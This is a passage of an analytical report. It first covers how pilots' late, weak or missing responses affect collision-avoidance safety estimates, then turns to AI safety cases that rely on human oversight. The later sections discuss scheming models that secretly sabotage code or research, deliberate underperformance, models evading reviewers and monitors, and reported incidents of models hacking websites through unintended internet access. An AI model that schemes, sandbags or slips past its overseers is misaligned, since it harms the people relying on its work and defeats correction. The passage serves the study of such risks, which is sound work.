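The average response rate is exactly 60%, yet using it makes the system look much safer than it is. If the rates were reversed, with 90% of crews responding in the dangerous encounters, the average would still be 60%, but the true risk ratio would be 11% and using the average would make the system look less safe than it is.

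In general, if p is the chance of a response in an encounter and b is the risk that a response would remove,

average risk removed = (average p × average b) + covariance of p and b.

An estimate that assumes a uniform response rate multiplies the average response rate by the average benefit of responding. It omits the covariance between response rate and benefit across encounters. If crews respond less often in encounters where a response would do more good, that covariance is negative and the estimate overstates the protection.

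To measure how large the error is, Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters from a statistical model of American airspace. The simulation included many more dangerous encounters than radar records, so they weighted each encounter by its real-world likelihood. In one version, every crew had a 66% chance of responding. In the other, each crew's chance came from the table of 336 combinations, and these chances also averaged 66%. With the varying rates, the risk ratio was 21% higher when both aircraft carried TCAS and 11% higher when only one did. These are relative increases, so a ratio of 10% would become 12.1% or 11.1%.

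The difference arose because crews in the model responded less often in the encounters where responding would have helped most. Many of these were head-on encounters in level flight. But the radar recordings used for the corresponding rows of the table included aircraft flying side by side, for example after departing from parallel runways, whose crews could probably see each other and safely ignore the advisory. A crew facing a real head-on threat might respond more readily, in which case the 21% is too high. The recordings cannot be used to check this because they contain very few encounters that would have ended in a near miss.

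Other simplifications could have raised or lowered the figure. Each simulated crew followed either all of its advisories or none, and those that followed them responded like the standard pilot. Where the table had no data for a combination, the model used a response rate of 50%. I would therefore treat the 21% as showing that the error can be substantial, but I would not use it to correct other studies.

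The simulations also suggest that safety calculations should weight compliance by risk. Encounters that began with a Climb or Descend advisory made up about 20% of the total but accounted for 88% of the risk that would exist without TCAS. In Europe, pilots complied with 31% of Climb and Descend advisories and 63% of Level Off advisories, for an overall rate of 55%. If risk in Europe were divided in the same way, and Level Off advisories accounted for the remaining 12%, the risk-weighted rate would be about 35%. This illustration mixes data from two airspaces, but the overall rate clearly gives most weight to the advisories that carry the least risk.

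### Simulating pilots who vary

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* tests several of the omissions together in simulation. Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters at 12,000 feet, all of which would end in a near miss without a collision avoidance system. The aircraft flew straight, turned, changed their vertical speed, or turned while changing it. Stroeve then used Monte Carlo simulation, running each encounter 20 times with random errors in altitude, distance and bearing, first with TCAS II on both aircraft and then with ACAS Xa on both.

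The pilots followed one of several models. When their timing varied, they took an average of 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Their acceleration varied slightly around the standard value. The table shows how many near misses remained per 10,000 encounters, with TCAS II before the slash and ACAS Xa after it.

| Pilots | Straight | Turns | Vertical changes | Turns and vertical changes |
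|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews standard | 0 / 0 | 21 / 0.5 | 18 / 16 | 39 / 34 |
| Always respond, but timing and strength vary | 0.2 / 0 | 23 / 3 | 23 / 21 | 46 / 49 |
| As above, but 10% ignore the first advisory and may reconsider | 12 / 14 | 39 / 31 | 47 / 43 | 76 / 95 |
| As above, but 10% ignore every advisory | 111 / 103 | 134 / 119 | 163 / 154 | 195 / 211 |
| One crew standard, the other never responds | 48 / 22 | 106 / 103 | 213 / 153 | 333 / 398 |

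With standard pilots, the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa changes the number of near misses by at most 20 per 10,000. If 10% of crews ignore every advisory, the number rises by 103 to 177 per 10,000 with either system. Stroeve concludes that pilot response affects safety far more than the choice of system does.

Most of that increase comes from the assumptions. If each crew ignores its advisories 10% of the time, neither responds in 100 of every 10,000 encounters, and all 100 end in a near miss because Stroeve chose encounters that would do so without a response. Even without those 100, non-response adds more near misses than the choice of system does in three of the four sets, the exception being encounters with turns only. The conclusion holds, but it depends on how often neither crew responds, and that rate is an assumption of the simulations, not a measurement.

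The usual formula also leaves out those 100. With a response rate of 90% and the TCAS II figures from the table, it predicts about 5, 29, 38 and 69 near misses in the four sets. The simulations with crews that ignore every advisory produced 111, 134, 163 and 195.

Many near misses are avoided if crews that ignore one advisory obey the next. In the third row of the table, a crew that ignored one advisory had a 90% chance of obeying the next, and a crew that obeyed had a 5% chance of ignoring the next. This eliminated more than half of the near misses in every set, and about nine tenths of them on straight courses. Assuming that people correct themselves when the system repeats or changes its advice could therefore greatly strengthen a safety argument, but there is little evidence for a 90% recovery rate. Stroeve notes that there are fewer data on later advisories, and cites the better compliance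 with them in the European radar study. But most of those advisories only told the crew to ease off, and crews responded poorly to the few that called for a stronger or different manoeuvre.

Variation in the timing and strength of pilots' responses alone had a smaller effect, but it affected ACAS Xa more than TCAS II. In the three sets with manoeuvres, near misses rose by 13% to 30% with TCAS II. With ACAS Xa, they rose by 34% and 43% in the two sets with vertical changes, and sixfold in the set with turns only, although from a very low level. In the most complicated set, ACAS Xa went from a small advantage over TCAS II to a small disadvantage. A comparison that uses only the standard pilot can therefore show an advantage that disappears with real crews.

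These simulated pilots respond better than the pilots recorded on radar. Their accelerations average the full standard value, and none of them stops at a third of the required climb rate, so the table leaves out the weakest responses. Stroeve also drew the speeds, turns and climb rates in the encounters evenly from fixed ranges, which makes difficult combinations far more common than in real traffic. The counts are useful for comparing pilots and systems, but not for estimating the risk in any actual airspace.

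Non-response can also make the outcome depend on tiny differences in the data. In one straight-line encounter where only one crew responded, the sensor errors in one run led TCAS II to order a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another run, it ordered the crew to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. Over 20 runs, there were 13 near misses with TCAS II and 5 with ACAS Xa. If the other crew had responded, the choice of direction would have mattered much less.

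Stroeve returned to these simulations in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Brussels. Its statistics for airliners come from the 2023 study, so they do not confirm it independently, but it adds an encounter in which a slow response is worse than none. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and turning towards each other. One crew receives an advisory to maintain its descent and the other an advisory to level off. There are three outcomes:

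- If both crews respond like the standard pilot, they pass 659 feet apart vertically.
- If the second crew ignores its advisory, ACAS Xa reverses the first crew's advisory to a climb, and they pass 450 feet apart.
- If the second crew responds slowly, the first crew again receives the reversal and starts to climb. The second crew has just begun to level off when its own advisory changes to a descent. The aircraft have a near miss.

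ACAS Xa could work around a crew that did nothing, because the crew's flight path stayed predictable. A crew that responded slowly changed its path just after the system had adapted to the old one. A model that includes only the probability that each crew responds would count the slow response as a success.

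## Can a system be designed for the response people really give?

Engineers can deal with slow and missing responses by training pilots to respond better, fitting the advice to the responses pilots actually give, or having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. ACAS Xa is the main attempt to fit the advice to the pilot.

TCAS II was a poor starting point for a system designed around pilots' real responses. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes its logic as the product of decades of manual adjustment by many organisations, and nobody has kept the reasons for some of the rules. Changing one rule could disrupt others. The paper proposes that engineers build models of sensors, aircraft and pilots from recorded data, and have a computer find the best advice for those models. An engineer who learned that pilots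 respond later than expected could correct the pilot model and run the optimisation again.

### Putting the pilot into the optimisation

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The model consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a score for how bad each outcome is. For each action, the probabilities depend only on the present state, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

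Here the state contains the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft and the time left until they are close horizontally. It also records the advisory on display and the advisory the pilot is flying. For example, "Climb/none" means that the system is displaying a climb advisory and the pilot has not yet responded.

In each second after a first advisory, the model pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond. The average delay is therefore 5 seconds, as in the standard pilot model. One pilot in six responds at once, about a third take longer than 5 seconds and 13% take longer than 10. Delays vary much more than in the onboard recordings, where the standard deviation was about 1.5 seconds. The advantage is that the state only has to record whether the pilot has responded, because the chance of responding does not depend on how long the pilot has waited.

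For later advisories, the pilot has a one in four chance of responding each second, for an average delay of 3 seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two versions of the model that differ in what the pilot does during that delay. In the simpler version, with 13 pilot states, a pilot who receives a new advisory stops following the old one, even if they haven't started following the new one. In the other, with 49 states, the pilot may keep following the old advisory.

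The penalties assigned to each event determine how readily the system alerts. A near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1, a first advisory 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthened advisory 0.009. An advisory is therefore worth issuing only if it reduces the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than about one percentage point. A tiny reward for each second without an advisory favors ending alerts once the danger has passed.

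The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are horizontally close. With k seconds left, the expected cost of action a in state s is

J(s, a, k) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′, k − 1),

where C is the immediate cost, P the probability of moving to state s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available a second later. The computer stores the results in a table, and in flight the system chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated encounter the costs were 0.044 for Descend, 0.055 for Climb and 0.046 for no advisory, so it issued Descend.

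The pilot model can change the advice in an otherwise identical situation. Suppose both aircraft are level and the pilot has just begun to follow a Descend advisory. The best action is sometimes to strengthen the advisory under the 49-state model, but never under the 13-state model, because in that model any new advisory carries a three-in-four risk that the pilot stops descending.

The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so each second it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speeds expected from a responding and a non-responding pilot, and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. This can be slow. In the same encounter, the probability that the pilot was responding did not reach 95% until ten seconds after the response began.

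### When the pilot model is wrong

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also optimised a version for an obedient pilot who always responds exactly 5 seconds after the first advisory and 3 seconds after later ones. They tested all three versions and TCAS II with each of the three pilot models, in half a million simulated encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. The table shows near misses per million encounters.

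| Simulated pilots | Logic built for obedient pilot | Logic built for 13-state pilot | Logic built for 49-state pilot | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient, with fixed delays | 58 | 59 | 73 | 113 |
| 13-state model | 140 | 72 | 79 | 269 |
| 49-state model | 93 | 65 | 67 | 206 |

The logic built for an obedient pilot did well with that pilot, but had 142% more near misses with the 13-state pilots and 61% more with the 49-state pilots. The logic built for the 13-state pilot had about half as many near misses as the obedient-pilot logic with the 13-state pilots, about 30% fewer with the 49-state pilots and practically the same number with the obedient pilot. It gave advisories in about 13% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the obedient-pilot logic and 47.5% for TCAS II.

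These results give good reason to model late responses, even with a rather crude distribution. They are weaker evidence about real crews, because every simulated pilot who responded accelerated as strongly as instructed and the average first delay was always 5 seconds. No simulated pilot behaved like the crews in the European radar data who barely moved the aircraft or never responded. The simulations also left out sensor errors, which the real TCAS II has to handle.

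### What reached ACAS Xa

ACAS Xa uses the same kind of table. Katz and colleagues, who include some of its developers, confirm that the optimisation contains a random pilot delay with the same type of distribution. Their list of the table's variables includes the previous advisory but no separate record of whether the pilot has responded, so it is unclear how much of the rest of the 2011 pilot model ACAS Xa kept.

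EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares ACAS Xa with TCAS II in simulation. The researchers assessed safety using close encounters generated from a statistical model of European traffic, equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. They counted advisories by replaying real encounters from twelve million flight hours of radar data.

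| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio when pilots follow their advisories, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have the system and one pilot does not respond | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Advisories in twelve million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that produce a corrective advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have the system and both pilots respond, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |

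EUROCONTROL puts the safety gain at 16% to 24% when pilots follow their advisories, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. When one pilot does not respond, the gain is about 47%. The risk ratios in the first two rows are not comparable, because the first row includes encounters with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. The number of advisories fell by about 60%, mostly because ACAS Xa is much less likely to issue one when aircraft are about to level off 1,000 feet apart.

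ACAS Xa did slightly worse than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had the system and both pilots responded. The extra near misses came from vertical chases, in which the aircraft climb or descend together. EUROCONTROL calculates that ACAS Xa's better performance when a pilot does not respond makes up for this if more than one pilot in 18 ignores advisories. In the European radar study, about one crew in eleven had not responded after 8 seconds, so the rate is probably high enough. But the calculation uses the gain for all altitudes, which may not apply in this band.

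ACAS Xa also gave the traffic advisory, which prepares the crew, too late more often than TCAS II did. In encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system, crews got less than 5 seconds' notice, or none, 104 times with ACAS Xa and 71 times with TCAS II. A surprised crew may need longer to act. The 15% of very close encounters without a corrective advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from omitting the advisory. EUROCONTROL recommends that training cover both points.

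A more serious limitation is that EUROCONTROL simulated only the standard pilot and a pilot who never responds. The validation therefore shows that ACAS Xa performs better than TCAS II when the pilot doesn't respond, but it didn't test late or weak responses, even though the designers had built random delay into the optimisation. Stroeve's simulations suggest that ACAS Xa handles varied responses worse in some encounters, where they increased near misses more than with TCAS II.

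Crews might also follow advisories more readily if fewer were unnecessary. This is plausible because advisories often come when nothing is wrong, but EUROCONTROL did not test it. Crews would also get less practice, with one advisory per 19,000 flight hours instead of one per 7,400. Researchers who compare compliance before and after the change to ACAS Xa will need to look at each type of advisory separately. The new system removes many Level Off advisories, which crews follow relatively often, so the overall compliance rate could fall even if no crew behaves differently.

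ACAS Xa is now approved as an optional replacement for TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that the European regulation allowing it took effect on 10 March 2025. Katz and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued a technical standard for ACAS Xa units, and they expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS Xa arrives. An opinion article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website says that airliners already carry an approved "AI-augmented" system that overrides controllers, a description that fits ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL's traffic model predicts that, while both systems are in use, more advisories will take an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. Some pilots are reluctant to follow such advisories.

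### Advice that keeps reversing

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) found that a 3-second delay in the pilot's response can be enough to make a collision avoidance system change its advice to follow what the pilot is doing. Julian and Kochenderfer studied VerticalCAS, a simplified system that they based on early versions of ACAS Xa. They trained nine small neural networks to reproduce its table, which reduced the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. The networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

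Simulation could test only a limited number of encounters, so Julian and Kochenderfer used a method that covers every encounter within stated limits. They divided the possible situations into 653,600 small cells. For each cell, a verification program worked out every advisory that the networks could give. The researchers then calculated, second by second, which cells the aircraft could reach. If no sequence of cells leads to a near miss, the system is safe under the assumptions.

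The networks passed when the pilot responded immediately and the other aircraft flew level. The two aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they came horizontally close. This held even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, about 0.16 g.

To represent a 3-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot might be following any of the last three advisories. Many near misses then became reachable, through a sequence like this:

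1. The other aircraft is slightly above, so the system advises a descent.
2. The pilot is still acting on an earlier Climb advisory and climbs past the other aircraft's altitude.
3. The other aircraft is now below, so the system reverses its advice to a climb.
4. The pilot begins to act on the Descend advisory and heads back towards the other aircraft.

Each new advisory is reasonable for the aircraft's position when it is issued, but by the time the pilot acts on it, the position has changed. The optimisation behind VerticalCAS assumed that pilots respond without delay, so nothing in its table of advisories discouraged this. Julian and Kochenderfer removed the failure by adding a penalty for repeated reversals while the system is running. In the analysis, the penalty prevented a second reversal, and the system kept the previous advisory instead. The pilot then had time to respond, and no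 near miss was reachable.

The method slightly exaggerates what the aircraft can do, so it can prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe. Some of the near misses it finds with a delayed pilot may be impossible in reality. The result still shows that a proof of safety for a prompt pilot may not hold for one who is 3 seconds late. It does not show that ACAS Xa has this fault, because ACAS Xa's optimisation includes a pilot delay and VerticalCAS's did not.

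A ban on second reversals also has a drawback, because a second reversal could be necessary if the other aircraft changes direction again. Julian and Kochenderfer's test could not include this case because the other aircraft always flew level. At Überlingen, strict conditions on reversals prevented even a single one that could have kept the aircraft apart.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

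The Airbus system that lets the autopilot fly an advisory also helps pilots follow one more accurately when flying by hand. It sends guidance to the flight director, the display that shows them how to steer. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011), from the European air traffic research programme, examines what would happen if all aircraft with TCAS II could respond automatically.

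The researchers simulated autopilots with different delays and accelerations. They assumed that one crew in five ignores advisories when flying by hand, and considered both the case where all of these crews would let the autopilot respond and the case where all of them would still refuse. The table shows the risk ratios for an acceleration of 0.25 g.

| Who flies the advisory | All crews comply | The same crews still refuse |
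|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, after 3 seconds | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| Autopilot, after 4 seconds | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| Autopilot, after 5 seconds | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Autopilot, after 7 seconds | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The risk ratio was 32.3% when crews flew the manoeuvre manually with the standard pilot's delays and one crew in five refused it. An autopilot that responded after 4 seconds reduced the ratio to 12.5% if every crew accepted the manoeuvre, but only to 30.9% if the same crews still refused. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from compliance rather than faster response. The study assumed both compliance rates, so it cannot show how many crews would actually let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

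The benefit of speed may be larger than these figures suggest. When the researchers replaced the standard pilot model with a more varied one based on onboard recordings, the risk ratio for manual flying rose only from 32.3% to 33.2%. But the pilots in that model all reached at least 730 feet per minute. In Chabert and Arino's earlier study, where slow pilots reached only 500 feet per minute, slow responses increased the risk far more. An autopilot would help more if many crews respond that weakly, as the radar data suggest some do.

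A slow autopilot can be worse than a pilot. With the same crews refusing, the 5-second autopilot led to a higher risk ratio than manual responses did. It was as fast as the standard pilot on first advisories, but it also took 5 seconds to follow later ones, while the standard pilot takes only 2.5. The SESAR researchers therefore recommend a delay of no more than 4 seconds.

Other risks arise because the autopilot flies advisories that a pilot would have ignored. Aircraft more often passed each other the opposite way from what the controller had planned. The researchers did not consider this a problem, because it resulted from more crews following their advisories. False alerts are a clearer concern, because an autopilot would have flown the advisories about non-existent aircraft near Washington just as it flies real ones, unless the crew intervened. Near Yaizu, the DC-10's crew avoided a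 collision by flying against their advisory, which the autopilot would not have done. But if the 747 had also responded automatically, it would have climbed as instructed, and the DC-10's crew would not have needed to fly against their advisory.

Because an autopilot responds faster than a pilot, engineers may also be tempted to issue advisories later. The SESAR researchers tested a version that issued advisories 3 seconds later and responded to them after 2 seconds. It still reduced the risk ratio by about 60% compared with manual flying and avoided some unnecessary advisories. In one simulated encounter, however, the delay changed a Descend advisory to a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, just as that aircraft started to climb. The vertical gap was 50 feet, compared with 1,200 feet when the advisory came at the usual time.

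### Training, better advice or automation?

| Remedy | Evidence of benefit | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Train pilots | Recent training goes with better compliance in a survey | Repeated practice for every crew, for an event most rarely meet |
| Fit the advice to pilots | ACAS Xa: 16–24% lower risk with standard pilots, 47% lower when one pilot does not respond | Long development, new equipment, logic that is hard to read |
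| Let the autopilot respond | Risk ratio falls from 32.3% to 12.5% in simulation if all crews accept it | Changes to each aircraft type, faithful execution of bad advice |

Training has the weakest evidence, since the association in Blajev's survey may reflect other differences between the pilots. Pritchett and Hansman found that people reacted closer to an alert when they could see its criterion, which gives some support for teaching pilots how the system decides. The SESAR figures roughly indicate the most that training could achieve. With a 5-second response and full compliance, the risk ratio was 15.5%, and real pilots who responded faster to later advisories would do slightly better. Perfect training would therefore come close to the automatic response, but no study here shows that training can persuade every crew to comply.

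ACAS Xa has had the most extensive testing. Katz and colleagues report 15 months of repeated tuning, two major flight tests with 279 scripted encounters in total, and a nine-month evaluation in normal operations. Crews have little to adjust to, because the new system keeps the same alerts and cockpit display, according to the European ATM Master Plan. Certification is harder. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand an optimised table by reading it, so regulators would also need confidence in the method that produced it.

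Better advice can make up for some late responses, and for one crew's failure to respond if the other crew complies. If the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system, better advice can't help a crew that ignores every advisory. The automatic response could help such crews the most, and the evidence for it is strong provided they leave the autopilot engaged. But a pilot who refuses an advisory because the other aircraft is in sight may also disconnect the autopilot.

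## Where do AI safety arguments count on a person to act correctly?

ICAO gave figures for pilots' responses, but AI developers who count on people to catch a model's errors usually describe that work with just a phrase, such as "default oversight" or "manual review". A reader has to examine each step of a safety argument to find out how much of it depends on those people.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme successfully

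In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case that Barrett and colleagues later reviewed. It covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, where a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might sabotage code or research, or steer people towards bad decisions. Proving that a model has good goals is very hard, so DeepMind argued that this one could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad. Barrett and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide the argument into two parts:

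1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people have deployed it, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is its poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

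The first part depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. To do either, a model under comparable supervision would therefore have to be as good at concealment as those few people.

This argument compares two quantities. If s is the model's stealth and n is the stealth it would need to get past the people watching it, the model is safe on this ground only if

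s < n.

DeepMind's tests measure s, but n depends on the overseers, and DeepMind inferred it from the comparison with employees. If reviewers are tired, rushed or poorly informed, n is lower, and a model that does badly on every stealth test might still get past them. Engineers similarly tested the TCAS II software in detail but assumed that pilots would follow its advice.

The tests of situational awareness offer some protection against this weakness, because weak oversight matters less if severe harm requires awareness and the model has none. Barrett and colleagues doubt both conditions. In essence, nine of the eleven tests all check whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file to complete its task. A model also has less need to work out its situation if an employee supplies the relevant information in a prompt or gives it a privileged account.

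### The reviewers' case against relying on people

The reviewers point out that the comparison with employees works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, people watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and AI agents resemble employees in the ways that matter for oversight.

They cite accidents as evidence that ordinary oversight is not enough. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got through the normal controls without any skilled concealment.

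These cases are good evidence that harmful changes can pass ordinary review, but weaker evidence against DeepMind's premise as a whole. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues chose as a threshold for severe harm. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", a standard that even the CrowdStrike outage may not meet. Companies also accept enormous numbers of changes, so an occasional disaster does not show that a saboteur could get a particular change through, though a scheming model might need to succeed only once.

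The reviewers also wrote what they call a counter-case, a structured argument that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion. It does not try to show that severe harm will happen. The counter-case on human oversight has five grounds:

- DeepMind did not describe the oversight in practical terms, such as who reviews what, who can refuse approval, how quickly anyone can intervene and how they would shut the model down.
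- It asserted that oversight of employees prevents severe harm, without demonstrating it.
- AI agents differ from employees. They work faster and on a larger scale, they can produce more than people can realistically review, and many copies of one model may fail in the same way.
- Oversight will probably be weaker in practice than DeepMind assumed, because companies have financial reasons to reduce it and people check less as they come to trust a system.
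- Reviewers have predictable failings, including fatigue from too many alerts and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Barrett and colleagues add that the monitors and logs people use to oversee AI systems are no longer an independent check if those systems helped to write them.

One of their hypothetical scenarios shows that an agent may need little stealth to cause harm. An engineer's coding agent changes the settings of a system close to live operation and submits the change with a plausible summary. The automated checks pass, and a reviewer approves the change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. An ordinary variation in load then brings down cloud services that payment processors, airlines and hospitals depend on. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. If it made an honest mistake, a safety case about scheming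 doesn't cover the outage, but a deliberate version of the same change would go through the same review.

DeepMind had anticipated much of this. According to the review, its researchers acknowledged that an AI agent might act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, or write code too advanced for people to understand. They also acknowledged that oversight may be weaker for AI than for employees, especially when reviewers have a lot of AI-written code to check, and that economic pressure may discourage developers from strengthening it. They expected the case to hold only for the near future, covering the model's immediate successors within four months.

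The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what follows from these reservations. DeepMind judged that its case held despite them. Barrett and colleagues think a developer who lists such reservations must either resolve them or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. That standard is appropriate if DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had or whether the case was exploratory research. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests. They suggest repairing the argument by limiting the claim to a particular workplace with specified oversight and measuring how well the reviewers and monitors there perform.

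### What Anthropic claims for human review

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic is more specific about what its people do. It judged the risk of misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 leading to a catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible". One safeguard is "mandatory manual review" of code before it enters shared codebases. Employees also report surprising behaviour, and an automatic monitor checks at least 10% of most users' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

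Anthropic writes that none of these measures gives very strong assurance alone. Together, they make it "reasonably confident" that it would probably detect a model of this ability if the model attempted many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage. It then examines eight routes to a catastrophe and rates how much each safeguard helps. Its reliance on people differs between the two that concern safety research:

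| Threat to safety research | How people help | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model often underperforms on purpose | They take part in all critical work and review it | Weak |
| The model sabotages a few important experiments | They watch what it does while working with it, supported by automatic monitoring and code review | Moderate |

Anthropic writes that no critical part of its research commonly relies on Claude "without frequent human participation and review". It concludes that a model that deliberately underperformed would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long. It expects this protection to weaken as it automates more of the research.

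Anthropic expects informal monitoring by researchers to be "especially effective" against targeted sabotage, because researchers can usually see which tools the model uses and what the tools return. It adds that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, since one discovery would lead Anthropic to search for the others.

In one respect, Anthropic's researchers have an easier task than pilots. A crew has only seconds to follow an advisory, whereas the researchers can miss most of a model's misaligned actions and still succeed, if there are enough actions and the damage is reversible. Suppose, for illustration, that they have an independent 5% chance of catching each action. The chance that they catch at least one is 95% after 60 actions, but only 14% after three. Anthropic classifies targeted sabotage as a threat that requires few misaligned actions, so the argument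 is weakest against a saboteur that acts rarely.

Anthropic admits that it put "only modest effort into evaluating the reliability of human reports" and did not test its automatic monitors end to end. Reviewers also face a growing volume of machine-written work. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. Requiring someone to review every change does not determine how much time or attention each change gets.

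The company has since raised its estimate of the overall risk. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company raised its general rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

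Oversight can fail before a reviewer has anything to judge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a retrospective review that it began after events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that the company would notice a model behaving badly. The failure was in the set-up of an evaluation, not in code review, so it does not show that Anthropic's code reviewers are careless, but it is direct evidence against assuming that someone will notice when a model behaves badly.

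The other episode involved conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content, so flagged messages reached no reviewer. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from its own teams. The danger here was misuse by people, but without a record a reviewer couldn't find misbehaviour by the model either.

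### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

Article 14 places its duties mainly on the companies that provide the systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can:

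- understand its abilities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

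Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, but it does not specify how many wrong outputs they must catch or how quickly they must act. A person who is aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such requirements are difficult to turn into criteria that an auditor can test. The requirement for two separate checks is more concrete, but its value depends on how independent the checks are. Two reviewers who see the same convincing image may make the same mistake, just as two flight crews who can see each other may both ignore their advisories.

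The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so regulators have not yet enforced Article 14. The delay has little effect on the DeepMind and Anthropic arguments, because a developer's internal use of a coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

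### Six steps from an output to an action

A claim that human oversight will prevent harm is easier to check when it specifies what the person has to do. Six things must happen:

| Step | Question for the safety argument | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The person receives the output | Does it reach someone who is responsible for checking it? | A setting switches off logging, so flagged messages reach no reviewer |
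| The person notices it | Does the warning sign stand out from everything else? | Models have unintended internet access and nobody realises |
| The person understands it | Can they tell what the output says or does? | An agent writes code too advanced for the reviewer |
| The person judges it correctly | Can they tell whether it is harmful? | A reviewer approves a plausible change that later causes an outage |
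| The person has the authority to act | May they stop it, and will their employer support them? | A reviewer may comment on a change but not block it |
| The person acts in time | Can they intervene before the harm is irreversible? | Faulty software sends four million orders in 45 minutes |

Every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds only about 74% of the time. A developer who shows that its reviewers are highly skilled has therefore given evidence for only part of the chain.

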